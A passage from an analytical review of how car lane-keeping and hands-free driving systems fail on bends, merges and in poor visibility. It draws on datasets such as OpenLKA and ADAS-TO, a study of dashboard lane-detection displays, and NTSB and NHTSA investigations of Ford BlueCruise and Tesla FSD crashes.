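This effect is small. At a curvature of 0.006, or a radius of 167 m, the shift is 8.327 × 0.006, or about 5 cm. The constant in the formula, an offset that applies even on a straight road, is four times as large. The formula would produce a shift of 1.2 m only on a bend with a radius of about 7 m, close to the tightest turn most cars can make. In their first paper, Wang and colleagues give the same slope but put the deviation at almost 1.5 m once curvature exceeds 0.05. At 0.05, the slope gives a shift of only 0.42 m.

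The formula therefore cannot describe the large drifts, possibly in part because of the data chosen. Wang and colleagues kept only the sharpest part of each bend, which one paper describes as the top 40% of curvature values and the other as the top 60%. This excludes much of the entry to the bend, where torque has to rise fastest. Their plots suggest that this matters, because cars deviated by different amounts at the same curvature when entering and leaving a bend, a difference that a formula based only on curvature cannot capture.

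Saturation of the steering motor could be another reason. Deviation may increase gradually with curvature while the motor has torque in reserve, but once the motor reaches its limit, deviation can increase by a metre in a few seconds. A line fitted mostly to cases below that limit would not predict such an increase.

### Tests that look for the limit

*Examining the effect of road horizontal alignment on the speed* (García, Camacho-Torregrosa and Padovani Baez, 2020) reports the highest speeds at which a 2017 BMW's lane keeping stayed on through curves. The researchers, based in Valencia, Spain, drove the car round 178 curves, on average more than ten times each. They excluded curves where something else, such as a slip road or a sharp crest, had probably interfered. Their formula for the remaining 132 gives the speeds below. The last column is calculated from those speeds and ignores banking.

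| Radius | Highest speed with lane keeping on | Lateral acceleration at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 57 km/h | 1.3 m/s² |
| 300 m | 74 km/h | 1.4 m/s² |
| 450 m | 94 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |
| 700 m | 115 km/h | 1.5 m/s² |

The acceleration barely changes while the radius more than triples, as one would expect if acceleration were the limit. It is also only about half of what the UN rule permits. On curves with a radius under 450 m, the fastest 15% of human drivers went faster than the BMW's system could.

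On curves with a radius under 170 m, lane keeping did not work even below 50 km/h, when the car needed little lateral acceleration, so an acceleration limit does not explain every failure. The camera may have been unable to follow the line round the bend, but García and colleagues could not determine which cause was responsible from the dashboard light they relied on.

In *A Bayesian approach to planning support on two-lane rural roads*, López, Moll and colleagues (2026) tested a 2018 Audi Q2 and a 2022 Volkswagen Tiguan on 159 km of rural road in the same province. The cars' systems initiated all the disengagements, and the researchers excluded any that poor markings might have caused. They divided the roads into 33 segments and measured how much each one turned per kilometre. According to their statistical model, automation stayed on for more than 90% of the distance where the road turned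 less than 90° per kilometre, but for less than 25% where it turned more than 360°.

Weak steering may not explain the whole drop, because both systems needed a speed of at least 65 km/h to stay on. The most winding segments all had a speed limit of 70 km/h, which left little room to slow down. Slowing for a tight bend reduces the torque needed to steer, but in these cars it could also switch lane keeping off.

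Counts of failures in ordinary driving make sharp curves look easier for automation than they are, because drivers are cautious and use it less there. *Use of Level 1 and 2 driving automation on horizontal curves*, an IIHS study of interstates and freeways, found that drivers used automation less as curves became sharper. In one car model, drivers were 71.6% less likely to use adaptive cruise control on curves with a radius under about 700 m than on straight or gently curving stretches.

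### How people take the same bends

Wang and colleagues report that skilled drivers in OpenLKA moved towards the outside of the lane before a sharp bend and then aimed for the inside. Lane keeping instead steered towards the middle of the lane and increased the steering angle as the road turned.

Human drivers follow a gentler curve than the lane does. If a road turns through 30° with a radius of 200 m, a driver who uses half a metre on either side of the middle of the lane can follow a radius of about 229 m, which reduces lateral acceleration by 13%. If the road turns through 60°, the reduction is only about 3%. On longer bends, the main benefit is probably the extra margin, since a car that starts half a metre inside the middle can drift further before it reaches the outer line.

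The comparison favours the human drivers, because Wang and colleagues describe people "with good driving skills", not average drivers. Cutting to the inside also brings the car closer to oncoming traffic on some bends, so a system that did the same would have to account for other vehicles. The drivers in OpenLKA moved away from oncoming vehicles, while lane keeping stayed in the centre of the lane. Wang and colleagues note that Tesla's FSD can already adjust its steering on curves and move away from large vehicles.

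To explore whether other software could learn to drive this way, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on more than 600 images paired with data from a skilled driver. The model then predicted the driver's next steering angle very closely. This is much easier than taking a bend, because the model also received ten steering readings from the previous tenth of a second. In one example, the readings rose from 5.93 to 7.34 degrees. Continuing at the same average rate gives 7.50, and the driver's next angle was 7.52.

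### Where the middle of the lane moves

A planner that aims for the middle of the lane has a problem where the lane changes width. If a lane is 3.6 m wide and its right-hand line curves away along an exit, the midpoint between the lines has moved 1 m to the right by the time they are 5.6 m apart. A planner that aims for this midpoint steers towards the exit, even though the camera has detected both lines correctly. If it kept the car a constant distance from the left-hand line instead, the car would go straight on.

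In one OpenLKA recording, the right-hand line split between a main road and a side road, and detection confidence for that line fell below 0.2. The car veered right and would probably have taken the exit if the driver had not intervened. Wang and colleagues class this as a planning failure, although the fall in confidence suggests that perception failed too. A recording from a merge is a clearer example of a planning failure. Confidence in both lines stayed steady, but the detected lane suddenly widened and the car moved right to centre itself.

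Some cars kept their lane better than others. At a merge with clear lane detection, an Ioniq 5 deviated 0.4 m to the left, and its lane keeping later disengaged. A Ford Mustang Mach-E stayed in the middle of its lane at a split. Wang and colleagues speculate that Ford designed its planner to follow the line that does not change, in this case the left one.

That explanation is a guess. OpenLKA has no record of what the Ford's camera detected, so the camera may never have picked up the exit line, leaving the planner with nothing to resolve. The sites also posed different problems, because a line closes in at a merge and leads away at a split. To compare the planners fairly, someone would have to drive both cars through the same merge and the same split several times.

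Recorded deviations are also less reliable at merges and splits than on bends, because they depend on which lane lines openpilot chooses. If openpilot switched from one right-hand line to another, the recorded deviation would jump even if the car went straight. The Ioniq's disengagement is stronger evidence of a problem because it comes from the car's own signals.

### Junctions and roadworks

Wang and colleagues list intersections, along with merges and splits, as places where cars often left the lane or disengaged. Lane lines usually stop at an intersection, and at 50 km/h a car takes about two seconds to cross a 28 m gap. The planner has to continue without lines until they resume, and going straight is wrong if the lanes on the far side are offset. Drivers also often take over at intersections to turn or stop, so a high number of disengagements there does not by itself indicate a planning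 problem.

Roadworks can combine several difficulties, including temporary lines that cross old ones, narrow lanes and sudden shifts to one side. The Florida tests included construction zones, but there is little evidence on how often lane keeping fails in them. Xu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Level 2/3 Automated Driving Technology on Road Work Zone Safety*, used a traffic simulation to count conflicts (near-misses and evasive manoeuvres). As the share of automated cars rose, single-vehicle conflicts became less common, but conflicts between vehicles could become more common.

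In the simulation, a car asked its driver to take over once it came within a set distance of the obstacle. This rule was an assumption of the model, so the disengagements don't show why lane keeping fails. Xu and colleagues also describe a takeover process in which the driver gets a request and time to respond, as at Level 3. A Level 2 driver may get neither when the car follows an old lane line into a row of cones.

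### Predicting which roads will cause trouble

A road agency cannot test every car on every road, so Wang and colleagues suggest using their model, which predicts drifts and disengagements, to estimate where lane keeping will work poorly. They trained two versions, a random forest and XGBoost. Both combine many decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, such as whether curvature is above a certain value. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the data and combines their predictions. XGBoost builds its trees in sequence, with each new tree correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

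Both versions use speed, curvature and labels for road markings, weather, lighting, road surface and road type. Wang and colleagues conclude that the risk of deviation rises significantly above a curvature of 0.006 per metre, and that operation typically becomes less reliable above 60.7 mph (98 km/h).

The curvature threshold corresponds to a radius of 167 m, close to the 170 m below which the BMW's lane keeping stopped working in Spain. This may be a coincidence, since the first figure is for drifting in a mixed fleet and the second is for switch-offs in a single car.

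Separate thresholds for speed and curvature are a poor guide because the lateral acceleration needed to stay in the lane depends on both. A bend with a curvature of 0.006 requires 4.4 m/s² at 60.7 mph but only 1.1 m/s² at 30 mph. A road just below both thresholds, with a curvature of 0.0055 and traffic at 60 mph, would still require 4.0 m/s². A straight motorway requires hardly any lateral acceleration, even at 70 mph.

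The thresholds also come from associations, so changing a road to meet them might not prevent failures. Roads with different speeds also differ in width, traffic and markings, which may explain part of speed's apparent effect. Some of the disengagements may have been the driver's choice. Wang and colleagues set the cutoff for a deviation at 0.25 m because that was the 75th percentile of deviations while lane keeping was on, so about a quarter of that driving necessarily counted as a deviation.

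Both models scored well for accuracy, but a road agency needs to know how they perform on roads that were not in the training data. Moments from the same drive are very similar, so a model can score well because the same bend was in its training data. A better test would be to leave whole roads out of the training data and test the models on those.

### Longer transitions or lower speeds?

Wang and colleagues recommend larger radii on fast roads, longer transition curves, gradual changes in banking, and lower speed limits or advisory speeds where a bend is too sharp. For the 200 m bend described earlier, the physics favours lower speeds:

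| Version of the bend | Lateral acceleration | Rate of increase on the way in |
|---|---|---|
| 108 km/h, 40 m transition | 4.5 m/s² | 3.4 m/s³ |
| 108 km/h, 80 m transition | 4.5 m/s² | 1.7 m/s³ |
| 86 km/h, 40 m transition | 2.9 m/s² | 1.7 m/s³ |

Doubling the length of the transition halves the rate at which torque must rise, but the car still cannot hold the bend within the UN limit. Slowing by a fifth also halves that rate and brings the acceleration below 3 m/s². A longer transition would help most where a car has enough torque for the bend but cannot apply it quickly enough. Wang and colleagues derive these measures from their formula and models and have not tested them by changing a road.

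An advisory speed works only if the driver or the car responds to it. Adaptive cruise control set to 108 km/h will hold that speed into the bend unless the system reads the sign, has the bend on its map or detects the bend in time. In cars like the two that López and colleagues tested, lane keeping needs a speed of at least 65 km/h, so slowing to a lower advisory speed would make it unavailable. That may be appropriate on a very winding road if the driver expects it. López and colleagues suggest signs or live notifications to tell drivers where automation is likely to work. They consider roads that turn between 90° and 225° per kilometre the most hazardous, perhaps because automation works there often enough for drivers to rely on it.

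Lower speeds give the driver more time at a merge or split, but the planner can still follow the wrong line. Continuing the lane line as a row of dots across the mouth of an exit could help, because it would give the camera a right-hand line that stays with the main road.

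## Which lane-keeping failures leave no disengagement in the record?

Suppose a car travelling at 108 km/h stops detecting the right-hand lane line for four seconds. It drifts half a metre, detects the line again and returns to the middle of the lane. The car has covered 120 m with poor information about its lane. Because the automation stayed on and the driver did nothing, ADAS-TO would have no clip of the failure. OpenLKA would contain the drift, but an analyst who searched only for switch-offs would miss it.

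A driver can respond to a failure like this only after noticing the drift or seeing a warning. Many cars show on the dashboard whether they detect the lane lines. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang and colleagues, October 2026) uses OpenLKA's failure set to test whether drivers can rely on that display.

### Three imperfect signals

Outsiders cannot see what a factory camera perceived, and there is no agreed standard for whether a line was detectable in a given second. Yang and colleagues therefore compared three signals, each of which they reduced to yes or no for every second of driving:

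- The displayed status: does the car report the lane as "not detected"?
- Perception confidence: is openpilot's confidence in the lane line below 0.5?
- Driver steering: within the next three seconds, does the driver's torque on the wheel exceed the 95th percentile for that car?

Only 16 of the 41 models in the failure set broadcast the displayed status in a form the researchers could decode. They dropped three, including a Toyota Alphard whose status never changed. The remaining 13 are eight Toyota and Lexus models, four Hyundais and one Honda. Their data cover 39,800 seconds, or about 11 hours, of driving on 89 routes.

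The makers send different kinds of status. Toyota sends a display state, Hyundai a confidence level from 0 to 3, and Honda a probability. Yang and colleagues count a Honda probability below 0.5 as "not detected". The Honda results therefore depend on a cutoff they chose, and the dashboard may change at a different value.

The meaning of the codes is also somewhat uncertain. Yang and colleagues interpret Toyota's state 2 as "not detected" and state 0 as inactive. Wang and colleagues describe a four-level signal of this kind, without naming a make, and interpret 2 as blurred detection and 0 as no detection. If their interpretation applies to Toyotas, the system detected the lane poorly, rather than not at all, during some of the "not detected" seconds.

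### Estimating a state that nobody observed

A latent-class model uses several imperfect signals to estimate something hidden. Medical researchers use such models to assess diagnostic tests when they have no perfect test for comparison. If three tests agree more often than chance would explain, they are probably all detecting the same disease. A test that often disagrees with the other two is probably less accurate.

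The hidden state here is whether the lane markings were hard to perceive in a given second, which Yang and colleagues call degraded. Each signal has a sensitivity (Se), the share of degraded seconds in which it answers yes, and a specificity (Sp), the share of other seconds in which it answers no. If π is the share of seconds that are degraded, the probability of any pattern of three answers is

Pr(pattern) = π × A + (1 − π) × B

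where A is the probability of that pattern in a degraded second and B is its probability in any other second. To get A, multiply Se for each signal that answers yes and 1 − Se for each that answers no. To get B, multiply 1 − Sp for each yes and Sp for each no.

Take the case in which the display shows the lane as detected, openpilot's confidence is low and the driver does not steer hard. With the study's estimates,

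A = (1 − 0.47) × 0.80 × (1 − 0.29) ≈ 0.30

B = 0.84 × (1 − 0.99) × 0.94 ≈ 0.008

The study puts the share of degraded seconds, π, at 0.13. With the pattern appearing in 30% of degraded seconds and 0.8% of other seconds, it should occur in 0.13 × 0.30 + 0.87 × 0.008, or about 4.6% of all seconds. About 85% of the seconds with the pattern would be degraded.

In practice, the researchers know how often each pattern occurred and work backward from those frequencies. Software adjusts the seven unknowns (π, three sensitivities and three specificities) until the predicted frequencies match the observed ones. Three yes-or-no signals produce eight patterns, but their shares must add up to 100%, so only seven of the shares are independent. Seven are just enough to estimate the unknowns, which leaves none to test the model's main assumption.

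The assumption is that the signals' errors are independent once the true state is fixed, so an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. This is doubtful for two cameras that face the same glare through the same windscreen.

### How often the display stays silent

| | All cars | Toyota and Lexus | Hyundai | Honda |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded seconds shown as "not detected" (95% interval) | 47% (34–62) | 46% (20–67) | 44% (33–63) | 79% (75–89) |
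| Other seconds shown as "detected" | 84% | 75% | 89% | 98% |
| Low-confidence episodes with no "not detected" report | 50% | 50% | 54% | 10% |
| Silent seconds per hour | 216 | 271 | 209 | 37 |

An episode is a period of at least two seconds in which openpilot's confidence stays low. A silent second is one in which confidence is low but the display shows the lane as detected. When the display did change during an episode, it usually changed immediately (the median delay was zero seconds), so a driver who sees no change in the first second or two has little reason to expect one later.

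The display also gives many false alarms. Only 30% of "not detected" seconds were degraded, and the share would be lower in ordinary driving. If 2% of seconds were degraded and the display performed equally well, it would be about 6%. Drivers who see many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones.

Worn paint does not have a consistent effect on the display. After adjustment for other conditions, Hyundais showed "not detected" in about 23% of seconds on faded markings and 14% on clear ones, and the Honda in 9% and 5%. Toyotas went the other way, with 21% on faded markings and 31% on clear ones. A statistical model that knew only which car it was predicted the display nearly as well as one that also knew the driving conditions. (The area under the curve, a score on which guessing gets 0.5 and perfect prediction gets 1, was 0.73 for the first and 0.80 for the second.)

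Drivers did not seem to react to the display either. Hard steering was 1.65 times as common after seconds marked "not detected" as after seconds marked "detected", but the difference disappeared once Yang and colleagues accounted for how much steering the road required.

### Frequent outages or long ones?

The Toyota result looks less strange when outages are measured by how long they last as well as how often they occur. A car that loses the lane for ten seconds 36 times an hour and a car that loses it for two minutes three times an hour both spend 10% of the hour without it. Only the second car's driver has to steer, because a ten-second outage is short enough to wait out.

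Yang and colleagues describe this with two rates. The loss rate is the chance that a "detected" display changes to "not detected" in the next second, and the recovery rate is the chance that it changes back. Over a long drive,

share of time not detected = loss rate / (loss rate + recovery rate)

and the average outage lasts 1 / recovery rate. With a loss rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.09, the display shows "not detected" 10% of the time, in outages that average 11 seconds.

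The Toyotas' display dropped out about as often on faded markings as on clear ones (0.95 times the rate) but came back sooner (1.57 times the recovery rate). Together, these two differences account for the fall in the share of time spent at "not detected", from 31% on clear markings to 21% on faded ones. The higher recovery rate could be due to chance, since the interval for that ratio runs from 0.89 to 2.78.

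In Hyundais, the median outage lasted 14 seconds on faded markings and 5 seconds on clear ones. The actual difference is larger, because 63% of the outages on faded markings were still in progress when the one-minute clip ended. A road agency that counted only how often cars lost the line could miss this effect of faded markings.

The Toyotas' display dropped out about eight times as often when something hid the lane markings as when the markings were clear, but the average outage was half as long, at about 12 seconds.

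### Does the car wander when the display is silent?

In 78% of silent seconds the driver was already steering, mostly around a sharp turn at a median speed of 29 km/h, so we can learn little about automation from them. The other 22%, or 48 seconds per hour of driving, are more worrying because the driver was applying little torque to the wheel and apparently leaving the steering to the car.

Yang and colleagues measured how much the car moved from side to side over the next three seconds, using the standard deviation of its position in the lane. The median was 12.2 cm after these silent seconds, compared with 4.2 cm when confidence was normal and the driver was equally passive. Much of that gap came from differences in speed, bends and car model. After adjustment for these, the difference was 5.4 cm, or about 60%. On straight roads, the car moved across more than 50 cm of its lane in 36%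 of cases after a silent second and in 3% of the others.

Some of this movement may not be real, because openpilot's estimate of the car's position is noisier when its confidence is low. If the error in the estimate is independent of the car's real movement, the two variances add. For example, if the car's position has a true standard deviation of 9 cm and the error has a standard deviation of 11.2 cm, the measured standard deviation is √(9² + 11.2²), or about 14.4 cm, which is 60% above the true value.

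Yang and colleagues point out that the difference was just as large in daylight and on clear markings, where the readings should be most reliable. However, openpilot's confidence was low in those silent seconds too, which weakens this argument. They propose repeating the test with high-precision positioning and a detailed lane map, which would measure the car's path without relying on the camera.

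It is also uncertain whether the driver or lane keeping was steering. Toyota's log records when lane keeping is steering, and the researchers used those records to justify a torque cutoff for all three makers. But a driver holding the wheel lightly on a straight street also applies little torque. Of the 500 silent seconds with a passive driver, 59% were on urban roads and 11% on highways, so some may have been manual driving.

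### How far the estimates hold

The 47% estimate changes little with the choices Yang and colleagues made. Varying the cutoff for low confidence from 0.3 to 0.7 gave estimates of 45–50%. Using only every fifth second, to reduce the similarity between neighbouring seconds, gave 49%. When they allowed for errors shared by the display and openpilot, the estimate fell to 39–45%. Shared errors would therefore make the display look better than it is.

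These checks do not cover a link between openpilot's confidence and the driver's steering. In a sharp turn, both signals are likely to indicate degraded markings, whether or not the lines are visible. The model could then wrongly classify the markings as degraded and count the display as silent when it had correctly shown the lane. This would make the display look worse than it is.

The steering signal has little influence on the result. The display showed "not detected" in 1,818 of the 4,054 seconds when openpilot's confidence was low, or 45%, almost the same as the model's 47%. Yang and colleagues take this as support for their estimate, but it also means the estimate is close to a direct comparison with openpilot. If openpilot's confidence is a poor guide to whether a factory camera could detect the line, the latent-class model does little to correct the resulting error. Human reviewers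 could check openpilot's reliability here by labelling a sample of the scenes.

Every clip comes from OpenLKA's failure set, so the figure of 216 silent seconds per hour applies to difficult driving rather than to driving in general. The lateral movement after a silent loss may also be larger than usual, because the set leaves out drives in which a silent loss had no effect.

The comparison between makers is even weaker, because Honda's figures come from 80 clips of one model, its estimate ranged from 58% to 95% across the checks, and the cars drove on different routes. The result shows that a display can follow openpilot's confidence much more closely than the Toyota and Hyundai displays did, but it does not establish a ranking of the three brands.

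### Two crashes with BlueCruise on

Some crashes show what can happen when automation reaches a limit and stays on. The best documented involve BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system for hands-free driving on mapped highways. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined two of them in detail. In both, the car stayed in its lane and hit a stationary vehicle. Lane keeping did not fail, but the logs show how a system can miss a hazard without disengaging.

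According to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), a Ford Mustang Mach-E struck a stopped car at 74.7 mph in San Antonio on 24 February 2024, killing the stopped car's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E struck a stopped car at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph work zone in Philadelphia and pushed it into a second car, killing the drivers of those two cars. Neither the Ford drivers nor the automation braked or steered before impact.

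The Philadelphia car recorded what its camera and radar detected:

| Time before impact | Vehicle detected ahead |
|---|---|
| 2.0 to 1.8 seconds | A moving vehicle 71 m ahead, to the right |
| 1.6 to 0.6 seconds | None |
| 0.4 seconds | A stationary vehicle 15 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |
| 0.2 seconds | A stationary vehicle 8 m ahead, confidence 0 out of 5 |

Automatic emergency braking required a confidence of 5. The car requested a collision warning only in the last fifth of a second, and BlueCruise itself gave no warning.

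Ford programmed adaptive cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed, because signs and bridges can resemble them and cause needless braking. The NTSB gives the threshold as 65 mph, while NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives it as 62 mph. The owner's manual does not mention the threshold. Above that speed, there is no fault to report when cruise control fails to slow for a stopped car, because the system is working as Ford intended.

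The driver-monitoring system also detected no inattention in either driver. In San Antonio, the driver looked at the road for at most 0.4 of the last five seconds and spent most of the rest looking at the central display. The software still classed him as attentive because it warned only after a driver had looked away for five continuous seconds, and a glance of 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In Philadelphia, the system recorded the driver's eyes as on the road for the full five seconds. A photograph from the system's camera shows her holding a dark object in front of her, and the NTSB concluded that she was probably using a phone.

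The Philadelphia record shows BlueCruise in hands-free mode before the crash and off after it. Counting every change from on to off as a takeover would place one at the moment of impact, although nobody had taken over. The equivalent module in the San Antonio car recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from NTSB investigators.

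The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. It cited distraction and overreliance on automation in each case, and alcohol in Philadelphia. The system's inability to detect the stopped car contributed to the San Antonio crash. The contributing factors in Philadelphia were the driver's speed and Ford's decision to let the system run well above the speed limit. The NTSB recommended that regulators require cars with partial automation to record its status, alerts and faults.

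NHTSA's investigation covers an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. By January 2025, when the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, it had found 32 crashes and 2,004 reports without a crash across these and other Ford models. In many of the reports, owners described braking hard because cruise control had not slowed for a stopped or slow vehicle. A log would show that braking as a driver-initiated takeover. If the driver is not watching, the same failure to slow can lead to a crash with no takeover in the record.

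The investigation was still open in February 2026, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Hands-Free Driving Systems Confuse Drivers, but Carmakers Push for More*. Ford told the newspaper that its technology is safer than unassisted driving if drivers pay attention.

Clearer warnings would help only if drivers noticed them. Jacobs reports in *Ford's hands-free BlueCruise under federal safety review following fatal crashes* that Ford ran a trial with GM's Super Cruise before launching BlueCruise. In that trial, 80% of participants missed critical cues when the system disengaged, and a quarter assumed the car could still steer itself if the lane markings disappeared. Ford says it improved its displays and alerts before the launch.

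### Tesla's system in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's FSD is closer to the problem Yang and colleagues studied, because it concerns whether a system can detect when its cameras have poor visibility. FSD relies entirely on cameras, and Tesla added software in 2021 to detect when their view has degraded. NHTSA opened a preliminary inquiry in October 2024 after four crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust. By March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal.

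NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, Tesla's FSD software either did not detect the poor visibility or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's materials showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began developing an update in June 2024. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time.

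Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged. The agency believes this could have led to under-reporting of crashes.

In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. It covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*. The analysis was still under way on 2 July, when the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) states that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded what FSD could handle, or that they needed to intervene.

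The letter asks Tesla which kinds of poor visibility FSD cannot recognise, and how long FSD takes to detect the kinds it can, alert the driver and disengage. It also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. The change could have reduced nuisance alerts, but it also made real alerts easier to miss.

NHTSA counts a crash in this investigation if FSD was on at any point from 15 seconds before the crash began. The count therefore includes crashes in which the system switched off or the driver took over just before impact.

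In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate inquiry into Teslas that ran red lights or drove against traffic with FSD engaged. The agency began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes. These cases concern what the system did while it was on, which a count of disengagements cannot measure.

In the case that most resembles a silent lane-keeping failure, a Tesla crossed the median of Route 55 and killed a man. Tesla reported that its driver assistance was engaged, according to Lambert (2026) in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*. The case is also one of the hardest to assess because the public record omits key details. "Engaged" alone does not establish whether the car had lost the lane, whether it warned the driver, or whether the driver was turning the wheel when it left the road. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal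 crashes*, found three more fatal crashes in federal filings with similar redactions.

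## How close to a crash are takeovers, and can they be foreseen?

Few takeovers happen close to a crash with the vehicle ahead. In ADAS-TO, Wang and colleagues classed 285 of 15,659 clips (1.8%) as critical because the time to collision was under 3 seconds or the headway was under 0.8 seconds when the driver took over. These clips are useful for finding takeovers that prevented a crash, but the criteria cover only danger from the vehicle ahead.

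### The 285 critical clips

The set includes 173 clips with a low time to collision and 127 with a short headway, and 15 of these meet both conditions. So 112 clips, or 39% of the set, qualified on headway alone, and some people follow that closely every day without incident.

Wang and colleagues sorted the clips by the hazard that their vision-language model had identified, then compared how the cars moved after the takeover.

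| Hazard | Clips | Share | Typical steering rate | Typical peak braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, such as a slow vehicle | 223 | 78.2% | 15.9° per second | 1.61 m/s² |
| Degraded infrastructure, such as faded lines or roadworks | 38 | 13.3% | 71.8° per second | 1.37 m/s² |
| Adverse environment, such as glare or a wet road | 24 | 8.4% | 13.1° per second | 1.22 m/s² |

Drivers on degraded roads turned the wheel more than four times as fast as drivers reacting to traffic, which fits the idea that they were correcting the car's position after it lost the lane. However, the degraded-road group has only 38 clips, and people turn the wheel faster at low speeds, so a fair comparison would have to account for speed.

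Drivers braked and steered most gently in bad weather or poor light. Wang and colleagues suggest that these drivers were being careful and so took over earlier. How the clips were sorted could also contribute. Each clip belongs to only one group, so a hard stop behind a slow van on a wet road may count as traffic, which would leave the milder cases in the environment group.

The braking figures are surprisingly low for a set meant to isolate near-crashes. A car braking at 1.61 m/s² from 108 km/h would take almost 19 seconds to stop. Still, in 172 of the clips the driver braked or released the brake abruptly, with a jerk of at least 5 m/s³. The clips in this set show a small margin, but only some of them show an emergency.

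### A filter that needs a vehicle ahead

Time to collision and headway can be calculated only when there is a vehicle in front. Wang and colleagues calculated them for the 5,543 clips in which the radar consistently tracked a vehicle and the car was closing on it at more than 0.5 m/s. The other 10,116 clips, or 65%, could not enter the critical set, whatever happened in them. They chose this filter because time to collision gives a definite physical limit, while the danger of a sideways drift depends on what is beside the car.

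The choice makes sense for finding near-misses with the vehicle in front, but it leaves out a car that drifts off an empty bend at night. It would also leave out the car that swung to within 5 cm of the line beside a truck, unless that car was closing on something ahead as well. Wang and colleagues found that when several problems coincide, such as worn lines on a bend in the rain, cars in OpenLKA often deviated by more than 0.8 m and needed the driver to take over immediately. None of those takeovers would count as critical in ADAS-TO if the road ahead was open.

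The critical clips include only takeovers in which the car is closing on a nearby vehicle, whereas OpenLKA's definition of a failure doesn't require other traffic. This difference largely explains why degraded infrastructure accounts for only 13.3% of the critical clips, while faded markings and low contrast are among the leading factors in OpenLKA's failures. Suppose that lost lane lines cause 500 of 1,000 dangerous takeovers and traffic causes the other 500, and that the car is closing on a nearby vehicle in 10% of the first group and 80% of the second. A filter that requires such a vehicle keeps 50 of the first group and 400 of the second, so the share caused by lost lines falls from 50% to 11%.

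The filter also misses some dangers in traffic. A car that follows dangerously close behind another at the same speed isn't closing on it, so its clip is ineligible. There is also no time-to-collision value when the car's sensors fail to detect a vehicle, as happened for about a second shortly before the BlueCruise crash in Philadelphia.

### Why time to collision falls while the driver brakes

Measuring the margin only at the moment of takeover misses conflicts that get worse afterwards. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of them, the lowest time to collision in the five seconds after the switch-off was below the lowest in the five seconds before it. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

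Closing shortens the gap, which lowers time to collision, while braking reduces the closing speed, which raises it. With s for the gap and c for the closing speed, Wang and Zhou give the net effect as

rate of change of TTC = −1 + s × b / c²

where b is how much harder the car is braking than the vehicle ahead. Without any braking, time to collision falls by one second every second. It starts to rise only when b exceeds c²/s.

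Suppose a car is a distance s = 30 m behind a van and closing at c = 6 m/s, so time to collision is 5 seconds and c²/s is 1.2 m/s². The driver brakes at 0.8 m/s² while the van keeps its speed.

| Time since braking began | Gap | Closing speed | Time to collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30.0 m | 6.0 m/s | 5.0 s |
| 1 s | 24.4 m | 5.2 m/s | 4.7 s |
| 3 s | 15.6 m | 3.6 m/s | 4.3 s |
| 5 s | 10.0 m | 2.0 m/s | 5.0 s |
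| 7.5 s | 7.5 m | 0 | None |

Time to collision falls for just over three seconds even though the driver is braking hard enough to avoid a crash. The gap stops shrinking at 7.5 m.

The minimum constant deceleration that avoids a collision is c²/2s, or 0.6 m/s² here, and at that level time to collision initially falls by half a second every second, a rate of −0.5. The psychologist David Lee worked out this relationship for an observer approaching an object. *Time for Space and the Stability of Prospective Control* describes a steady rate of −0.5 as constant deceleration that ends exactly at the target. At −0.5 or above, deceleration is sufficient to stop in time, according to *Perceiving Collision Impacts in Alzheimer’s Disease*. A driver can therefore have the situation under control while time to collision is falling.

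The danger does grow while the braking is weaker than c²/2s. If the driver in the example took two seconds to start braking, the gap would shrink to 18 m and the braking needed would rise from 0.6 to 1.0 m/s². Drivers also press the pedal gradually, so their initial braking may be too weak. Wang and Zhou found that drivers' peak braking generally exceeded c²/2s, especially in takeovers that involved braking. This is reassuring, although the formula assumes that the vehicle ahead doesn't slow down.

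The 78.5% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the way the events were selected makes a high figure likely. If time to collision is still falling when the automation switches off, the next reading will usually be the lowest so far, and the event counts toward the 78.5% even if the difference is a hundredth of a second. The size of the fall is more informative. Across takeovers with a valid measurement, the median minimum time to collision fell from 12.8 seconds before the switch-off to 8.7 seconds after it, which is still far from a crash. The 1.2-second figure is when the averaged curve reaches its lowest point, so individual drivers may have reached theirs much earlier or later.

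Wang and Zhou also estimated how long the conflicts took to resolve. They counted a conflict as resolved once the car had stopped closing on the vehicle ahead, or time to collision had returned to its earlier level, for at least a second. By their estimate, about three-quarters of the 2,031 conflicts resolved within five seconds, and half within 2.1 seconds. They observed the resolution in only 1,021 cases. In another 772, the vehicle ahead disappeared from the record first, perhaps because it turned off the road or the sensor lost it. The estimate assumes that these conflicts would have resolved like the others. The recordings also can't show whether the automation would have braked in time if the driver had waited.

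### A wider search for dangerous takeovers

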